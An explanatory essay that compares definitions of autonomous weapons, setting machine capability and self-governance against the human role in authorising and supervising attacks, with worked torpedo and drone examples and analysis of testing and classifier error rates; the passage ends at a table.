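# What makes a weapon autonomous: the machine's abilities or its relationship to human command

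## Two questions behind one word

An autonomous weapon is, roughly, a weapon that can find and attack a target without a person's help. Machines have done parts of this work since at least the Second World War, when German submarines fired a torpedo that steered towards the noise of a ship's propeller. Software can now do far more of it, and governments, lawyers and engineers have argued for over a decade about which weapons count as autonomous.

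People find it hard to agree on what makes a weapon autonomous partly because they use the word to answer two different questions. One is how well the machine can run itself, and the other is what part people keep in authorising, directing, watching and stopping it. Two experts with different questions in mind can agree on every fact about a weapon and still disagree about whether it is autonomous.

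Much of the diplomacy happens under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty that regulates weapons that may cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. Its member states took up lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) in 2013 and later created a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) to work on them. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining LAWS in September 2026.

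### How an attack runs

Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a working paper for the think tank Center for a New American Security, count as parts of a weapon system the munition, the platform that launches it, the sensors, the process for choosing targets and the communications links. These parts may sit on several different vehicles, so a very simple missile can belong to a very capable weapon system if a radar and a computer elsewhere find the targets.

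An attack consists of several tasks. Boulanin (2016), in *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a working paper of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), lists them as searching for, detecting, identifying and tracking a target, ranking it against other targets, and attacking it. Scharre and Horowitz divide the attack further and include aiming, timing the shot, homing in and detonation. A machine can do some of these tasks while a person does the others. For example, when a fighter pilot shoots at an aircraft beyond visual range, a computer identifies the other plane from radar data and the missile steers itself. The pilot never sees the target but decides whether to attack it.

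To do any such job without help, a machine has to sense, decide and act. Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017), in *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, the full SIPRI study that followed the working paper, explain the three functions like this:

- **Sense:** sensors collect data about the surroundings and software interprets the data, often by comparing patterns in it with stored examples.
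- **Decide:** control software works out what to do next. In a landmine this comes down to one rule: if the weight on the mine is between X and Y kilograms, detonate. A long-range air-to-air missile has a goal (hit this aircraft) and a model of how the world works, and its software looks for the quickest and most energy-efficient route.
- **Act:** motors, wings, wheels or the weapon itself carry out the result.

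The mine and the missile both sense, decide and act, so if a machine does all three, we can infer little about how sophisticated it is and nothing about who is supervising it.

Much of the vocabulary for the human side comes from Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense (DoD) policy on autonomy in weapons. Its glossary (DoD, 2023) defines an operator as a person who operates a platform or weapon system, which in practice means whoever activates, directs or supervises the weapon in use. Activation is the human act after which the weapon may carry out its functions, such as launching a missile or switching a gun to automatic fire. The disagreement is about what happens after activation, since everyone in the debate assumes that some such act takes place. Heather Roff, a researcher interviewed in *The Problem of Defining Autonomous Weapons* (Conn, 2016), mentions what the UK Ministry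 of Defence calls the Empty Hangar Problem: nobody expects to walk into a hangar and find that the plane has gone off to war by itself.

DoD classifies a weapon as autonomous based on whether it can "select and engage" targets at that stage. Engaging a target means applying force to it. The meaning of "select" is less clear. DoD defines it as identifying an individual target, or a specific group of targets, for engagement. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but every tank of a certain model does not. Discussing an earlier version of the directive, Roff complained that nobody really knows what the word covers and asked whether it means "select" or just "detect".

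Her question matters because a homing missile has to pick its target out from the background to hit it. Scharre and Horowitz reply that if this counts as selecting, autonomous weapons have existed for nearly three-quarters of a century and the whole debate is unwarranted. Their definition therefore depends on what the human has decided: a weapon is autonomous if the people using it intend it to attack targets that no human has specifically chosen. This solves the problem with homing missiles, but it also means that the same sensor, running the same calculation, can count as selecting a target on one mission and not on the next.

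### One drone on three days

Imagine an armed drone that can plan its own route, fly around a storm, tell a tank from a bus, and change its plan if the tank drives into the woods. On Monday its operator sends it over a valley. It finds a tank, transmits a picture and circles until she approves the strike or calls it off. On Tuesday she changes one setting and sends the drone back with its radio switched off. Now it attacks any tank it finds in the valley, and nobody can call it off.

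The word "autonomous" can refer to how well a machine runs itself or to what part humans keep. The drone could run itself equally well on Monday and Tuesday, because nobody changed the software that flies it and recognises tanks. The human part did change. On Monday a person approved a strike on one particular tank. On Tuesday a person chose a valley, a type of target and a launch time, and the drone did the rest. Someone who defines autonomy by the machine's ability should therefore judge the drone equally autonomous on both days, while someone who defines it by the human part should give a different answer for each.

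On Wednesday the operator sends a cruder drone, which flies in straight lines and dives at anything that emits a certain radio signal. It cannot distinguish a tank's radio from an ambulance's, and a cheap decoy would fool it, but nobody is watching it or able to call it back. So the drone least able to handle its surroundings operates with less human involvement than Monday's clever one.

One could count the setting as part of the machine and say that Monday's drone was unable to attack without approval. This is a fair reading of "able", but it treats permission as an ability. The machine's ability would then change every time the operator changed her orders, and the question about the machine would become the question about people.

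Militaries and manufacturers already separate a weapon's abilities from its relationship to human command. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes a drone from the American company Anduril that can carry out a whole mission alone, although the company's chief executive has said that an operator still makes the final decision on each attack.

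### Scharre's classification

Paul Scharre, who co-wrote the 2015 working paper, sorted the uses of the word into three dimensions. Boulanin and Verbruggen built on his scheme in the SIPRI study.

**The command-and-control relationship.** This question is about people, and an account of autonomy based on it is a command-relationship approach. A weapon is semi-autonomous (human in the loop) if it needs human input at some stage before it applies force, like Monday's drone. It is operator-supervised (human on the loop) if it can attack without further input while a human watches and can intervene. Tuesday's drone would have been operator-supervised if the operator had left the radio on and stayed ready to abort. With the radio off, no human could intervene, which puts the human out of the loop. Some systems switch between these arrangements during a mission, depending on the task, the surroundings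 and the legal limits. Boulanin and Verbruggen note that engineers sometimes call this "sliding autonomy".

The technical approach to autonomy concerns the sophistication of the machine's decision-making. Boulanin and Verbruggen describe this as "the actual ability of a system to exercise control over its own behaviour", which they call self-governance, and to "deal with uncertainties in its operating environment". People who take this approach often sort machines into automatic, automated and autonomous ones. An automatic machine responds mechanically and cannot handle surprises. Automated and autonomous machines can both cope with some variation, and experts disagree about what separates them. Boulanin and Verbruggen concede that it has proved difficult to determine which category a given system belongs in.

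Scharre and Horowitz call this dimension the complexity of the machine, which isn't quite the same thing. Complicated software can cope badly with an unfamiliar road, and a simple device can do well where nothing unexpected happens. SIPRI's wording seems better because it describes what the machine can do, which engineers can at least try to test.

**The type of function** is the job the machine does alone, and focusing on it leads to what SIPRI calls the functional approach. Scharre and Horowitz compare a mine with a toaster. Both use simple switches and leave humans out of the loop once they are on, but they differ in function because the mine kills people.

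Scharre and Horowitz say that the three dimensions are independent. This looks right conceptually, and the imaginary drones show how the first two can vary separately. In practice, though, greater ability and less human involvement will often occur together, which may be why people confuse them. A commander has more reason to give up control of a machine that copes well, and Just Security observes that restrictions on how militaries use these weapons often come from what the technology still can't do.

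### What machine autonomy is not

Philosophers also use "autonomy" in a different sense, which applies to persons. A morally autonomous person can ask what she ought to do, reject a goal someone gives her, and take the blame for her actions. Neither question about weapons concerns moral autonomy. A self-governing machine controls its own actions in pursuit of a goal that humans have set. The air-to-air missile finds its own route to the aircraft, but it cannot consider whether it ought to go there.

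Specialists describe planning software in terms of "beliefs", "desires" and "intentions", but Boulanin and Verbruggen point out that these are numbers. A robot's "desire" to pick up an object could be a score of 1 if it picks the object up, 0 if it doesn't, and maybe 0.5 if it picks it up and drops it. They add that flexible planning does not amount to free will, because control systems do only what they are programmed to do. That claim needs qualifying for software that learns from examples, since no programmer writes out the rule it ends up following, but following such a rule is still not the same as making a moral judgement.

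Some people would rather drop the word. Boulanin and Verbruggen cite two researchers, Stensson and Jansson, who hold that machines cannot be autonomous by definition, because the term implies qualities that technology can't have. They also cite the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, which wrote in 2012 that there are no fully autonomous weapon systems, just as there are no fully autonomous sailors or marines. The comparison with marines helps separate freedom of action from moral agency, though the board may not have meant it that way. A marine under strict orders is still a moral agent despite having little freedom of action, while Tuesday's drone has a lot of freedom of action but is not a moral agent. Scharre and Horowitz keep the word "autonomous" but reserve "decision" for humans in their definitions. In "sense, decide and act", then, "decide" only means that software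 computes the next action.

The distinction bears on who is responsible for an attack. "You can't offload your moral obligation to a non-moral agent," Roff told Conn. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a negotiating draft from that December, takes the same view of legal duties. Under the draft, international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict, binds states, parties to a conflict and individuals, not machines, and responsibility cannot be transferred to a machine. It may be difficult to work out which human is responsible for Tuesday's strike, but calling the drone autonomous does not make the drone responsible.

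### Why the choice of definition matters

The definition of "autonomous" determines which weapons a rule covers. Suppose a treaty bans autonomous weapons without defining the term. If "autonomous" means highly capable of running itself, the ban covers the clever drone even on Monday, when a person approves every strike, but not the crude one that nobody can recall. If it means that no human approves the particular target, the ban covers Tuesday's and Wednesday's missions but not Monday's. Boulanin reports that states differed this widely at the early CCW meetings, where some defined autonomy so broadly that it covered weapons already in service, and others so narrowly that it covered only weapons that did not yet exist.

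Scharre and Horowitz think the broad definitions are almost certainly wrong. They counted at least 30 countries with defensive systems that can fire by themselves under human supervision, and they argue that a definition that includes large numbers of existing weapons misses what is new about future ones. Their argument has some merit, since few militaries would agree to give up all their homing missiles. But they start from a view about which weapons ought to cause concern and base the definition on it. Someone who believes that militaries have already delegated too much to machines has no reason to accept that view, and will want a definition that covers the weapons in service now.

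## Autonomy as control over the machine's own behaviour

Self-governance, a machine's control over its own actions, is half of the technical approach to autonomy. Even a washing machine has such control in some sense, so a definition of autonomous weapons based on self-governance must specify which kind of control counts. A useful engineering concept for this is the feedback loop, in which a machine acts, measures the result and uses that measurement to determine its next action.

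### The feedback loop

Imagine a simple version of the torpedo that steers towards a ship's noise. Six things describe what it does:

- The **state** (x) is everything that matters about the situation at a given moment, such as where the torpedo and the ship are and which way each is heading.
- The **observation** (o) is what the sensors pick up of the state. Here it is the direction or loudness of the noise, which the sensors may get slightly wrong.
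- The **action** (a) is what the torpedo does next, such as turning its rudder.
- The **rule** (r) is the part of the software that turns an observation into an action.
- The **goal** (g) is the result that the rule works towards.
- **Disturbances** (d) are whatever else changes the state, such as a current or a sudden turn by the ship.

At each step t, the rule produces an action, and the action and the disturbances together produce the next state:

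aₜ = r(oₜ, g)

xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, aₜ, dₜ)

The letter f stands for how the world works, here how the water, the rudder and the ship behave. The sensors observe the new state, the torpedo applies the rule again, and the cycle repeats until the torpedo hits something or runs out of power. People write r and set g before the launch, and self-governance concerns how much r can do afterwards.

### A torpedo under four kinds of control

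In its simplest form, the torpedo runs straight ahead and explodes if the noise exceeds a set level. This is a fixed response to a trigger. The designers had a goal in mind, but the rule contains no term for that goal, and the torpedo cannot use the result of its action because the explosion destroys it.

A torpedo with a rudder can use feedback to steer towards a set goal. Suppose the goal is to have the noise of a ship dead ahead, at an angle of zero, and the rule is to turn by half the angle that the sensors measure. If the ship is 20 degrees to the right, the torpedo turns 10 degrees, which leaves 10. It then turns 5. If a current pushes its nose 4 degrees the wrong way during that second turn, the next reading is 9 degrees instead of 5, and the torpedo turns 4.5. The software has no representation of the current, but the rule still corrects for it because its effect shows up in the reading.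 A torpedo instructed to turn 20 degrees and then go straight would have stayed 4 degrees off. However, the feedback rule cannot fully correct for a repeated push. If the current pushed by 4 degrees at every step, the torpedo would settle at 8 degrees off, where each correction only cancels the latest push.

A more advanced torpedo chooses among plans. Suppose a ship is two nautical miles away, moving at 18 knots at right angles to the line between them, and the torpedo travels at 24 knots. If the torpedo keeps pointing at the noise, it ends up behind the ship and takes more than 11 minutes to catch it. If it aims about 49 degrees ahead of the ship, it takes about seven and a half minutes. With ten minutes of battery left, only the second plan works. The feedback torpedo could never take this route because its rule treats any angle other than zero as an error.

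To find the faster route, the software needs a model of the world (its own approximation of f) and a way to score the predicted result of each plan against g. It also needs some memory, m, since a single reading of the ship's direction doesn't reveal its speed. The rule is now aₜ = r(oₜ, mₜ, g), so the same reading can lead to different actions depending on what came before it. Boulanin and Verbruggen call this deliberative control. They call it reactive control when rules lead straight from a situation to an action, as with both the trigger and the simple steering. Deliberative control is more flexible because the software can handle situations that its designers did not foresee.

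Finally, the rule itself can change during use. Suppose the ship drops a decoy that sounds like a propeller. The torpedo heads for it and passes through the spot without touching a hull, so its software lowers the score it gives to that type of sound. When the sensors pick up the same sound again, the torpedo turns away. Engineers call this online learning. In offline learning, developers train the software and freeze it before use, so a weapon can contain a learned rule that stays fixed during an attack. Boulanin and Verbruggen warn that a system that keeps learning during use might learn something nobody intended. But even the torpedo that learns about decoys keeps the same goal of hunting the ship and changes only its method.

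### Automatic, automated and autonomous

Machines are usually labelled automatic, automated or autonomous. A torpedo that has only a trigger is clearly automatic, but it is harder to distinguish automated machines from autonomous ones.

In a chapter of Williams and Scharre's *Autonomous Systems* (2015), a book for NATO policymakers, Andrew Williams distinguishes automated from autonomous systems in wording borrowed from the UK Ministry of Defence. He describes an automated system as one that follows a "pre-defined set of rules", so anyone who knows the rules can predict its output. An autonomous system can understand "higher-level intent and direction" and work out for itself how to achieve the result people want. Its overall activity is predictable, but its individual actions may not be.

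The order "Sink that ship" gives a torpedo a goal, while "Keep that ship out of the harbour tonight" expresses an intent, and sinking the ship is only one way to carry it out. If the ship turned round and sailed home, a machine that understood the intent would leave it alone, but a torpedo that only planned how to sink it would keep chasing it.

However, some machines fall between following known rules and acting on intent. The planning torpedo follows predefined rules, which makes it automated, but it also chooses between alternatives without help, which sounds autonomous. The learning torpedo has no fixed rule, but it understands no better than the others why anyone wants the ship sunk. Acting on intent has to do with where g comes from, and a machine doesn't affect that by rewriting r, however often it does so. Acting on intent therefore isn't the next step up from learning.

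Williams also proposes a test based on predictability, in which autonomous systems, unlike automatic ones, will not always produce the same output from the same inputs and conditions. This seems like a poor test of self-governance. Boulanin and Verbruggen mention that a robot vacuum cleaner might turn left or right at random when it meets an obstacle, so that it doesn't repeat a failed move forever. The vacuum cleaner passes the test, while a torpedo that plans but has no random element fails it. Williams partly recognises the problem. He concedes in a footnote that a critic could describe some of these processes as very complicated automatic ones, and replies that a truly self-governing system must be able to learn and adapt.

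If so, only the learning torpedo is autonomous. An industry group that advised NATO in 2004 set a lower threshold for autonomy. Williams reports that the group divided systems into remotely controlled, automated, autonomous without learning, and autonomous with learning. The planning torpedo would count as autonomous on this scale because it pursues a goal, even though its rules are fixed. The group placed nearly all the drones then in use in the two lowest categories.

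Some experts doubt that any line separates automated from autonomous systems. Boulanin and Verbruggen cite David Mindell, an engineer and historian of technology at MIT, for the view that autonomous systems are only more complex and intelligent automated ones. In the IEEE Spectrum interview *Why Fully Autonomous Robot Cars Hail From the 20th Century*, Mindell argued that the real frontier is machines with different levels of autonomy at different moments, under a human operator. His book *Our Robots, Ourselves* (2015) treats full autonomy as a myth. If he is right that a machine's level of autonomy keeps changing, any single label for it will be wrong for part of the mission.

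The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) reported in 2019 that there was "no clear technical distinction" between automated and autonomous systems and no general agreement on what the words mean. Taddeo and Blanchard (2022) quote the ICRC and disagree in *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems*. They grant that the distinction may look blurred to lawyers and ethicists, but they think computer scientists who study software agents draw it fairly clearly. Williams thinks the distinction is needed to understand autonomy but "almost irrelevant" to deciding how much control humans should have.

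### Autonomous with respect to what

One way round the dispute is to define autonomy relative to specific goals. Antsaklis (2020), in *Autonomy and metrics of autonomy*, compares the word to "optimal", which means little until someone specifies what to optimise and within which limits. He defines a system as autonomous with respect to a set of goals if it can achieve them under a set of uncertainties without external intervention. A car's cruise control, for example, has the goal of holding a steady speed despite hills, gusts of wind and a cold engine. Antsaklis concludes that every autonomous system is a control system, because it needs goals and a mechanism for achieving them.

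His definition leaves out how the machine achieves its goals. Sensors, feedback and machine learning are only means, and designers who knew everything about a machine and its surroundings could program each action in advance, without feedback. His account specifies what each torpedo is autonomous with respect to, which is more informative than any of the three labels. The feedback torpedo is autonomous with respect to pointing at a noise in a current, and the planning torpedo with respect to catching a crossing ship on a limited battery, but neither is autonomous with respect to choosing which ship to attack.

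Antsaklis also proposes a way to measure the level of autonomy, L:

L = (measure of the set of goals) × (measure of the set of uncertainties)

This works well for two machines with the same goals, because the one that can handle more uncertainty gets the higher score, but less well for machines with different goals. If the measure were a simple count, a torpedo that could achieve one goal in twelve kinds of conditions would get the same score as one that could achieve four goals in three kinds of conditions, and it's not obvious that they are equally autonomous. Counting goals is also somewhat arbitrary, since "sink the ship" could be one goal or several (find it, approach it, hit it).

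Antsaklis's example of a steel mill helps explain "higher-level intent". The lowest control loops keep the rollers turning at set speeds. A higher loop chooses those speeds based on the orders to fill, the maintenance schedule and the machines available. The action of the upper loop is therefore the goal of the lower one. Similarly, the torpedo's planner sets a heading for the steering, and the submarine's crew sets a target for the planner. Software could also choose the target, but somebody further up would then have to give that software a goal, such as closing a strait to enemy shipping. If this is right, how far a machine acts on intent depends on how many of the loops run inside it, which supports Mindell's view that the difference is one of degree.

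It also makes the "intent" standard seem less far-fetched. Taddeo and Blanchard objected in 2022 that AI systems lacked the cognitive capabilities the standard refers to and were very unlikely to gain them. That judgement now looks weaker in at least one respect, because AI agents routinely work out for themselves how to carry out loosely worded instructions. It is harder to test whether they understand the reason behind an order.

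### Taddeo and Blanchard's definition

Taddeo and Blanchard compared twelve definitions from states and international organisations before they wrote their own, which they intended to be neutral about whether autonomous weapons are acceptable. An autonomous weapon, on their definition, meets these conditions:

- It is an "artificial agent". In computer science, an agent is anything that senses its surroundings and acts on them.
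- "At the very minimum", it can "change its own internal states" to achieve a goal or set of goals that it has been given.
- It can do this in a changing environment, without the direct intervention of another agent.
- It "may also" have some ability to change its own "transition rules", again without another agent's intervention.
- Its users deploy it to exert kinetic (physical) force against an object or a person.
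- To that end, it can "identify, select or attack the target" without another agent's intervention.

They add that people can operate such a weapon with a human in, on or out of the loop.

An internal state is the machine's configuration at a given moment. In the torpedo, this is roughly m, which includes the stored readings, the estimate of the ship's speed and the current plan. A transition rule, which can be called u, determines how one internal state leads to the next:

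mₜ₊₁ = u(mₜ, oₜ)

When the planning torpedo takes a new reading and revises its estimate of the ship's speed, m changes and u stays the same. When the learning torpedo starts to score propeller sounds differently because of the decoy, u changes as well. Taddeo and Blanchard require only the ability to make the first kind of change. They call a machine autonomous if it can change its internal states without another agent's direct intervention, and automatic or automated if it cannot. They state that both rule-based and learning systems can qualify as autonomous.

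The definition is a good example of the technical approach because it separates autonomy from control. Taddeo and Blanchard argue that automation removes the need for human intervention but still allows human control. A weapon that can attack without help keeps that ability even when an operator is watching and can abort the attack. The drone therefore counts as autonomous both on Monday, when it circled until its operator approved the strike, and on Tuesday, when its radio was off. It would count even if it could only identify the tank alone, because the definition joins its list of tasks with "or".

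### Lundgren and Wood's objections

Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a November draft, call this definition "demanding" and reject it. They treat autonomy as a matter of degree, so they were unlikely to accept a yes-or-no definition. But they mainly test whether the definition picks out the weapons that people in the international debate usually have in mind, and they think it fails for several reasons.

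They first object to the word "agent". In ethics and law, an agent is someone who can make genuine choices and take responsibility for them. No machine can do that, so a definition that requires agency would apply only to science fiction. (They also point out that a human clone would arguably be an artificial agent, which makes the definition too broad as well as too narrow.) This objection relies on a meaning that Taddeo and Blanchard did not intend. They take the term from computer science, where a vacuum cleaner can be an agent, and say they want to avoid describing machines as if they were human. Still, diplomats and lawyers will read the definition too, and "machine" or "system" would have been clearer to them.

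The objection about malfunctions is more convincing. A torpedo with a jammed rudder is not "able" to steer, and a weapon with a broken sensor may not be able to identify anything. Read strictly, the definition excludes such weapons, so a regulation based on it would exempt them, even though regulators would especially want to cover faulty weapons. Lundgren and Wood raise the same objection to the US definition, which covers weapons that "can" select and engage targets. One can easily fix this by asking what the weapon is able to do when it works properly, as they do in their own proposal.

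They also object to the conditions about purpose and force. If a weapon has to be on a mission to exert force, then an armed drone stops being an autonomous weapon whenever its users send it out only to observe, and a self-driving car becomes one if an insurgent uses it to ram a gate. Requiring kinetic force also leaves out machines that jam signals or attack computer networks. These points seem right, but they concern the word "weapon" more than "autonomous".

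The most serious objection is that the definition would make every autonomous weapon unlawful. States must review new weapons before using them, and Lundgren and Wood argue that a weapon able to alter its own program in the field almost certainly couldn't pass the review. If "autonomous" meant being able to learn in the field, the definition alone would settle whether militaries may use autonomous weapons. In their view, Taddeo and Blanchard's definition goes "far beyond" even this, since it treats the ability to change internal states, and potentially programming, as essential. They conclude that deploying any system with this ability would be illegal.

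The wording of the definition doesn't support this. The words "may also" make changing the transition rules optional, so a weapon can meet the definition without being able to change them. Taddeo and Blanchard write that autonomous weapons can function without adapting capabilities. If Lundgren and Wood are right about learning, some of the weapons that meet the definition would be unlawful, and the rest would be unaffected.

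The only change required is to internal states, so a ban on weapons that meet this requirement would be very broad. A guided missile changes its internal state every time it updates its estimate of where it is. Lundgren and Wood cite missile interceptors and missiles that home in on radar as autonomous weapons that have existed for decades, and they don't suggest that these are all illegal.

Taddeo and Blanchard's explanation of internal states gives some support to the view that the compulsory condition includes learning. Their example is a neural network, and they count its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to an input, as part of its configuration. Changing the weights amounts to changing the rule, so the condition might seem to cover learning. The difficulty is general, because a learned rule can always be described as part of m and the learning procedure as a fixed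 u. But the definition only requires that a machine can change some of its internal states, not all of them, and Taddeo and Blanchard state explicitly that rule-based systems qualify, which shows that they did not mean to require learning. Lundgren and Wood note that Taddeo and Blanchard's later criticisms of autonomous weapons assume that the weapons learn during use. This may be a problem for those criticisms, but it doesn't add a requirement to the definition.

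### How little the minimum requires

The minimum looks too easy to meet. A heating system that stores the last temperature reading and switches itself on at six changes its internal states to achieve a goal, in a changing environment, without help. So does an email program that checks for new messages. The definition excludes them only because they are not weapons. Almost any weapon with a computer that tracks a target will meet the minimum, so whether a weapon counts as autonomous depends mostly on whether it can "identify, select or attack". That condition is close to the American "select and engage", which Lundgren and Wood put under the "standard view" and criticise for being too broad, so the definition they call demanding may cover just as much.

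Where the minimum does exclude something, the boundary is hard to defend. Taddeo and Blanchard classify the landmine as automatic because it has no goal and only reacts when someone steps on it. But their example of an autonomous weapon that cannot adapt has a sensor that detects an incoming object and an algorithm that responds by firing at it. In terms of the feedback loop, both weapons respond to a trigger in a fixed way. Taddeo and Blanchard could reply that the second weapon has a goal, such as protecting a base, but one could equally say that the mine's goal is to protect a road.

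With a counter, the mine could ignore the first three vehicles and explode under the fourth. It would then have an internal state that changes without human help and serves a purpose, hitting the middle of a convoy. Few people would say that the counter makes the mine autonomous. A stricter reading is possible, because Taddeo and Blanchard draw on an older account by the philosopher Luciano Floridi and the computer scientist Jeff Sanders, who require an agent to be able to change state without directly responding to anything outside it. The counter fails this test because it changes only when a vehicle passes. But a mine with a clock that switches it off after a month would pass, and the feedback torpedo would fail because it stores nothing and only responds to its readings.

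A definition could instead set a higher minimum for autonomy. If it required learning during use, Lundgren and Wood's objection about unlawfulness would be a serious one. If it required choosing among plans, it would exclude mines, simple homing devices, and a crude drone that dives at any matching radio signal and that nobody can call back. But it would include an air-to-air missile that plans its own route to the one aircraft its pilot chose.

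## Autonomy as coping with an uncertain environment

In the technical approach, a machine's autonomy also depends on how well it copes with environmental uncertainty, meaning whatever it cannot know or foresee about its surroundings. A torpedo that plans clever routes in a calm bay is of little use if it loses track of its target in rough water.

In a 2004 article that Boulanin quotes, Sebastian Thrun, a roboticist who later led the early work on Google's self-driving cars, defines autonomy as a robot's "ability to accommodate variations in its environment". He adds that people often measure it by relating how much the environment can vary to the robot's mean time between failures and other signs of performance.

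### Thrun's measure

A machine's mean time between failures is its running time divided by the number of times it fails. Suppose a fast warehouse robot gets stuck twice in 200 hours in an empty building, or once every 100 hours on average, but about once an hour in a building full of people. A slower robot gets stuck every 40 hours in either building. The fast robot is more reliable in the empty building, but on Thrun's account the slow one is more autonomous, because people walking about hardly affect it. A factory robot that welds for months without a mistake would also rank low in autonomy if it only works when every part arrives in exactly the same place.

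Antsaklis's measure multiplies a machine's goals by the uncertainties under which it can achieve them. Thrun also counts how often the machine fails, which seems important for weapons. A drone's ability to tell a tank from a bus isn't very reassuring if nobody knows how often it gets this wrong.

To measure autonomy this way, testers need a scale for how much the surroundings vary, a definition of failure, and enough running time in each setting. With a warehouse robot, they could count the people in the building, treat getting stuck as a failure, and leave the robot running for a month, but testing weapons this way is much harder.

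A one-way attack drone flies once and destroys itself if it succeeds, so testers would have to count failures per attack instead of per hour. Serious failures should also be rare, and measuring rare events takes many trials. To be 95% confident that a drone attacks the wrong object less than once in 1,000 attempts, testers need about 3,000 attempts without a single mistake. (A drone that made one such mistake per 1,000 attempts would have only a 5% chance of making none in 3,000.) Those 3,000 attempts cover only one set of conditions, and testing every combination of four kinds of weather, five kinds of terrain and three times of day would take 180,000. Simulations would cost less, but the less they resembled the battlefield, the less reliable their results would be.

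It is also unclear what counts as a failure. When a drone turns back because it can't identify a vehicle, that could count as failing to destroy a target or as avoiding a mistake. A broken propeller is a failure too, but it isn't evidence of how the drone copes with the unfamiliar. A single average would count a missed tank and a destroyed ambulance equally. Someone has to decide how much worse it is to destroy the ambulance, because engineers can't determine that by testing.

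Variation in a weapon's surroundings has no natural unit, so it's hard to say whether fog is a bigger change than new camouflage. The enemy also changes the surroundings on purpose after seeing how a weapon works, so a score from spring may be wrong by summer.

### What a weapon cannot know

*Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition*, a 2025 review of software that recognises targets in radar images, lists the problems such software has to withstand: image noise, partly hidden targets, vehicles in unusual positions, unfamiliar categories, new sensors and jamming. These problems call for different remedies, and a machine that handles one well may be hopeless at another.

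Sensor noise is the easiest source of uncertainty to deal with. Suppose a range finder is typically off by 10 metres, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. Software can filter the readings, in the simplest case by averaging them. The average of 25 readings is typically off by only 2 metres, because random errors partly cancel out. But at five readings a second, 25 readings take five seconds, and a truck travelling at 36 kilometres per hour moves 50 metres in that time. The filter therefore needs a model of how the truck moves, and its estimate will be briefly wrong if the driver brakes. Averaging also doesn't remove errors that are always in the same direction, such as those from a misaligned camera.

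Objects that were absent from the training data are harder. A classifier, the software that assigns objects to categories, often gives each category a score, with the scores adding up to one. If its only categories are tank, truck and bus, it has to treat a combine harvester as one of these. Engineers can set a confidence threshold so that the weapon doesn't attack unless the score for "tank" is above, say, 0.9. This works if the harvester gets 0.4 for tank, 0.35 for truck and 0.25 for bus. However, the scores only compare the available categories, so a harvester that looks a bit like a tank and nothing like a truck or bus could get 0.95 for tank. Other software is designed to detect directly that an object doesn't resemble the training data. It also needs a threshold, and one that is too strict will reject a real tank that has branches tied to it.

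Sometimes the object is familiar but the conditions have changed. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) uses the term "covariate shift" for a change in the inputs, such as a different brightness or contrast. A picture of a tank at dusk, for example, may not look like any of the pictures the software learned from. More varied training data can help.

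If the changed conditions affect the flight, the machine can replan. DroneXL's *Ukraine’s AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality* (2025) describes a test in which light rain pushed an attack drone called the D4 off course. The operators did not intervene, and the drone found its target after 20 minutes. The drone navigated well, but a drone that looks only for its target won't notice if a crowd gathers next to it in that time. Replanning also fails if the software doesn't account for an obstacle. Shumlianskyi (2026), in *American Hornet*, reports that the Hornet, an American-made attack drone that Ukraine uses, has missed when its automatic guidance ignored small obstacles.

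Unlike random noise, enemy deception is chosen to work against the weapon, so the weapon's average accuracy is a poor guide to how it will perform. The evidence on decoys is mixed. Breaking Defense reports that fake Ukrainian rocket launchers and radars routinely fool Russian drone operators, and that image-recognition software has proved even easier to deceive. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, lists decoys among the main problems for target recognition but also credits AI with spotting decoys that fool the human eye. Both could be right at different times, since CSIS adds that engineers have to keep retraining the software as the enemy changes tactics.

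A second sensor can help detect deception. A heat camera may show that an inflatable tank is cold, unless someone has put a heater inside it. Similarly, Shumlianskyi suggests that the Hornet may carry a satellite receiver mainly to detect false navigation signals, since it can navigate by other means.

The hardest kind of uncertainty is about context that no sensor records. A tank crew may have agreed over the radio to surrender, or a ceasefire may have started an hour ago, and the tank looks the same. Even when there is a visible sign, such as raised hands, the machine has to interpret it correctly. In a 2012 talk, Thrun gave a similar example from driving. A car should ignore a plastic bag blowing across the road but not a policeman signalling it to stop, and the technology of the time couldn't handle this reliably. The problem is plausible in war too. CSIS quotes a captured Russian soldier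 who had seen only drones on the battlefield, and no Ukrainian soldiers until he surrendered.

A weapon can be programmed to abort when it is uncertain about a target, but this only helps if something in its sensor data lowers its confidence. If a tank's crew has surrendered by radio, the classifier can still correctly identify the tank with 99% confidence. Adjusting the confidence threshold or improving the camera wouldn't reveal the surrender. People can make such surprises less likely by limiting where and for how long the weapon operates, or they can keep a radio link and send it new information. Aborting also carries risks, because an armed drone with a nearly empty battery may come down where it endangers people.

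### How many flagged vehicles are targets

A classifier with low error rates can still be wrong about most of the vehicles it flags as targets. Suppose 1,000 vehicles pass through a valley and 10 of them are targets. If the classifier flags 95% of the targets and 2% of the other vehicles, it will flag, on average, 9.5 targets and 19.8 other vehicles, so only about 32% of its flags will be correct. Most are wrong because the other vehicles outnumber the targets 99 to 1, so even a 2% error rate produces many false flags.

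In general, if p is the share of vehicles that are targets, d is the share of targets that the classifier finds, and w is the share of other vehicles that it wrongly flags, then:

share of flags that are correct = (p × d) / (p × d + (1 − p) × w)

Now suppose it starts to snow, and the classifier wrongly flags 10% of the other vehicles instead of 2%. It still finds 95% of the targets, but it now also flags 99 other vehicles, and the share of correct flags falls to about 9%. The table compares this with a few other changes, all with 1,000 vehicles:

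| Situation | Targets | Found | Wrongly flagged | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original conditions | 10 | 95% | 2% | 9.5 | 19.8 | 32% |
| Snow | 10 | 95% | 10% | 9.5 | 99 | 9% |
| Stricter threshold | 10 | 70% | 0.5% | 7 | 5 | 59% |
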